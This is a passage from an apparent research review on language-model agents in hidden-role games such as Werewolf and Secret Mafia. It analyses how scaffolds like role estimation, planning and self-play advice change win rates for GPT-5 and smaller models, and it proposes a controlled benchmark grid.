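The test with GPT-5-mini shows the largest effect. In the system tested, one agent reads the discussion, votes and eliminations and estimates the roles, with a confidence level for each. The other uses that assessment to choose a broad strategy, such as building a coalition against a suspect, and then decides what to say or do. The paper credits this system to Phoebus but also labels it "team_awu", the name of another entrant, so it may not be part of the winning agent.

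The published percentages are consistent with the first and last versions each playing 20 games, 12 on the village side and 8 as mafia. If so, village wins rose from 1 to 9 and mafia wins from 2 to 5. Even with so few games, an overall increase from 3 wins to 14 is very unlikely to be chance, although the true gain could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 percentage points.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The two-agent system made no invalid moves, but the paper doesn't report how many the minimal prompt produced. A village win rate of 8% is about what random voting achieves in the seven-player Werewolf game. A reasoning model that can read the rules ought to do better, so the minimal prompt may have left out something basic, such as how to vote. The two-agent system also used more computation, and the paper doesn't describe the opponents.

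GPT-5-nano's baseline is more informative because it was a ReAct agent. The first addition was code that did mostly bookkeeping, sorting the messages and listing the living players and legal targets. The second made the model write down its beliefs about roles, its current goals and a plan of action. For the third, the team ran batches of self-play, extracted advice from winning games and removed conflicting rules. One rule from this advice tells a villager to vote with the majority in early rounds to build credibility.

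Together these additions raised the overall win rate by 26 points. Village wins rose from 16% to 60% and mafia wins from 88% to 96%, which is consistent with 25 games per side. The total gain is probably real, but each individual step added 8 to 10 points, which is within its margin of error.

In both tests on GPT-5 models, the village gained more than the mafia, whereas most scaffold additions in earlier experiments helped the evil side at least as much. Part of the reason is that GPT-5-nano's mafia already won 88% of the time and had little room to improve. GPT-5-mini's mafia had plenty of room and still gained less, but that comparison rests on 8 mafia games per version. Several teams also noticed that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafia, which might limit how much a scaffold can help that side.

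### Do better models need less scaffolding?

One view is that better models take over the scaffold's work, doing unprompted the steps that designers had to add for earlier models. The 2023 systems for selecting messages became mostly unnecessary once a whole game fit into the prompt. The separate Thinker network helped GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4. In Avalon, the full DeepSeek-R1 did about as well without a belief graph as GRAIL did with one. Ellawela's results also fit this view, since evil players became more patient with higher reasoning effort and no new instructions.

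The opposing view is that scaffolds help more when the model is able to use them. A role estimate helps only if the model uses it, and gpt-4.1-mini often failed to copy the solver's answers that Xu, Meng and colleagues gave it. The trained selector by Xu, Yu and colleagues helped GPT-4 more than LLaMA-7B. In the *MINDGAMES* tests, training-free scaffolds had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B but added 26 and 55 points for the two GPT-5 models.

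That last comparison supports the second view less strongly than it appears to, because the teams used different scaffolds, baselines and probably opponents. GPT-5-mini also had a much lower starting win rate than GPT-5-nano despite being the stronger model, which suggests that its baseline prompt was unusually poor and made the scaffold look more effective.

The grid by Zhang and colleagues allows a fairer check, since every model received the same prompts. Models with higher baseline win rates tended to gain more from the full scaffold, with a correlation of about 0.67. Chance would tend to make this correlation negative, because an unlucky baseline makes the later gain look larger. But with five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Size doesn't predict the gain either, since the 4-billion-parameter model gained 13 points and the 14-billion-parameter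 model gained 8.

Both views could be right at different levels of model strength. A very weak model can't follow the scaffold's instructions, a middling one can follow them and needs them, and a very strong one may do the same reasoning unprompted. The gain from the scaffold would rise with model strength and then fall. The results above are compatible with this pattern, but no experiment has tested one scaffold across the whole range, so it remains a guess.

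How long a scaffold remains useful as models improve probably also depends on what it supplies. Guessing roles, imagining an audience and checking a draft for leaks use only information already in the prompt, so a better model could learn to do them without the scaffold. A program can also provide things the model doesn't have, such as a record of earlier games, a source of random numbers or a policy trained on thousands of results. For example, better reasoning can't recover the details of a game that nobody recorded. These parts should keep their value longer, provided the information itself is useful.

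### The missing grid

No one appears to have published a study that tests several scaffolds with each of several frontier models in a hidden-role game. *Game Arena* compares commercial models, but in only one scaffold. *Lies We Can See* varies the scaffold widely, but with only GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B. In that paper, the same change to the crew's scaffold had a much larger effect with GPT-4.1-mini than with Qwen3.6-27B, so results from one model may not generalise to others.

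The organisers of the MindGames competition have released a tool that would make such an experiment easier. The reference set in *MINDGAMES* includes four of the best Efficient agents for Secret Mafia, frozen so that they don't change between tests. A new agent plays 96 games against them on a fixed schedule that rotates its seat and its opponents. The random seeds are also fixed, so every agent tested gets the same deals. The tool reports results by role and counts the agent's errors separately from its opponents' errors.

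Running four models with four scaffolds on this schedule would take 1,536 games. The difference between two scaffolds, averaged over the four models, would have a margin of error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the average one in the grid of small models, but not to tell which model benefits most. One of the four scaffolds could be a placebo and another a plain agent with a larger reasoning budget.

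The reference agents may be too weak for this purpose, since all of them run on models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. If a frontier model already wins nearly every game as mafia without a scaffold, as GPT-5-nano did in its own team's tests, no scaffold can measurably improve its results on that side. One of the four reference agents also forfeited 9% of its games in the competition. An experiment on frontier models would need stronger opponents, also held fixed.
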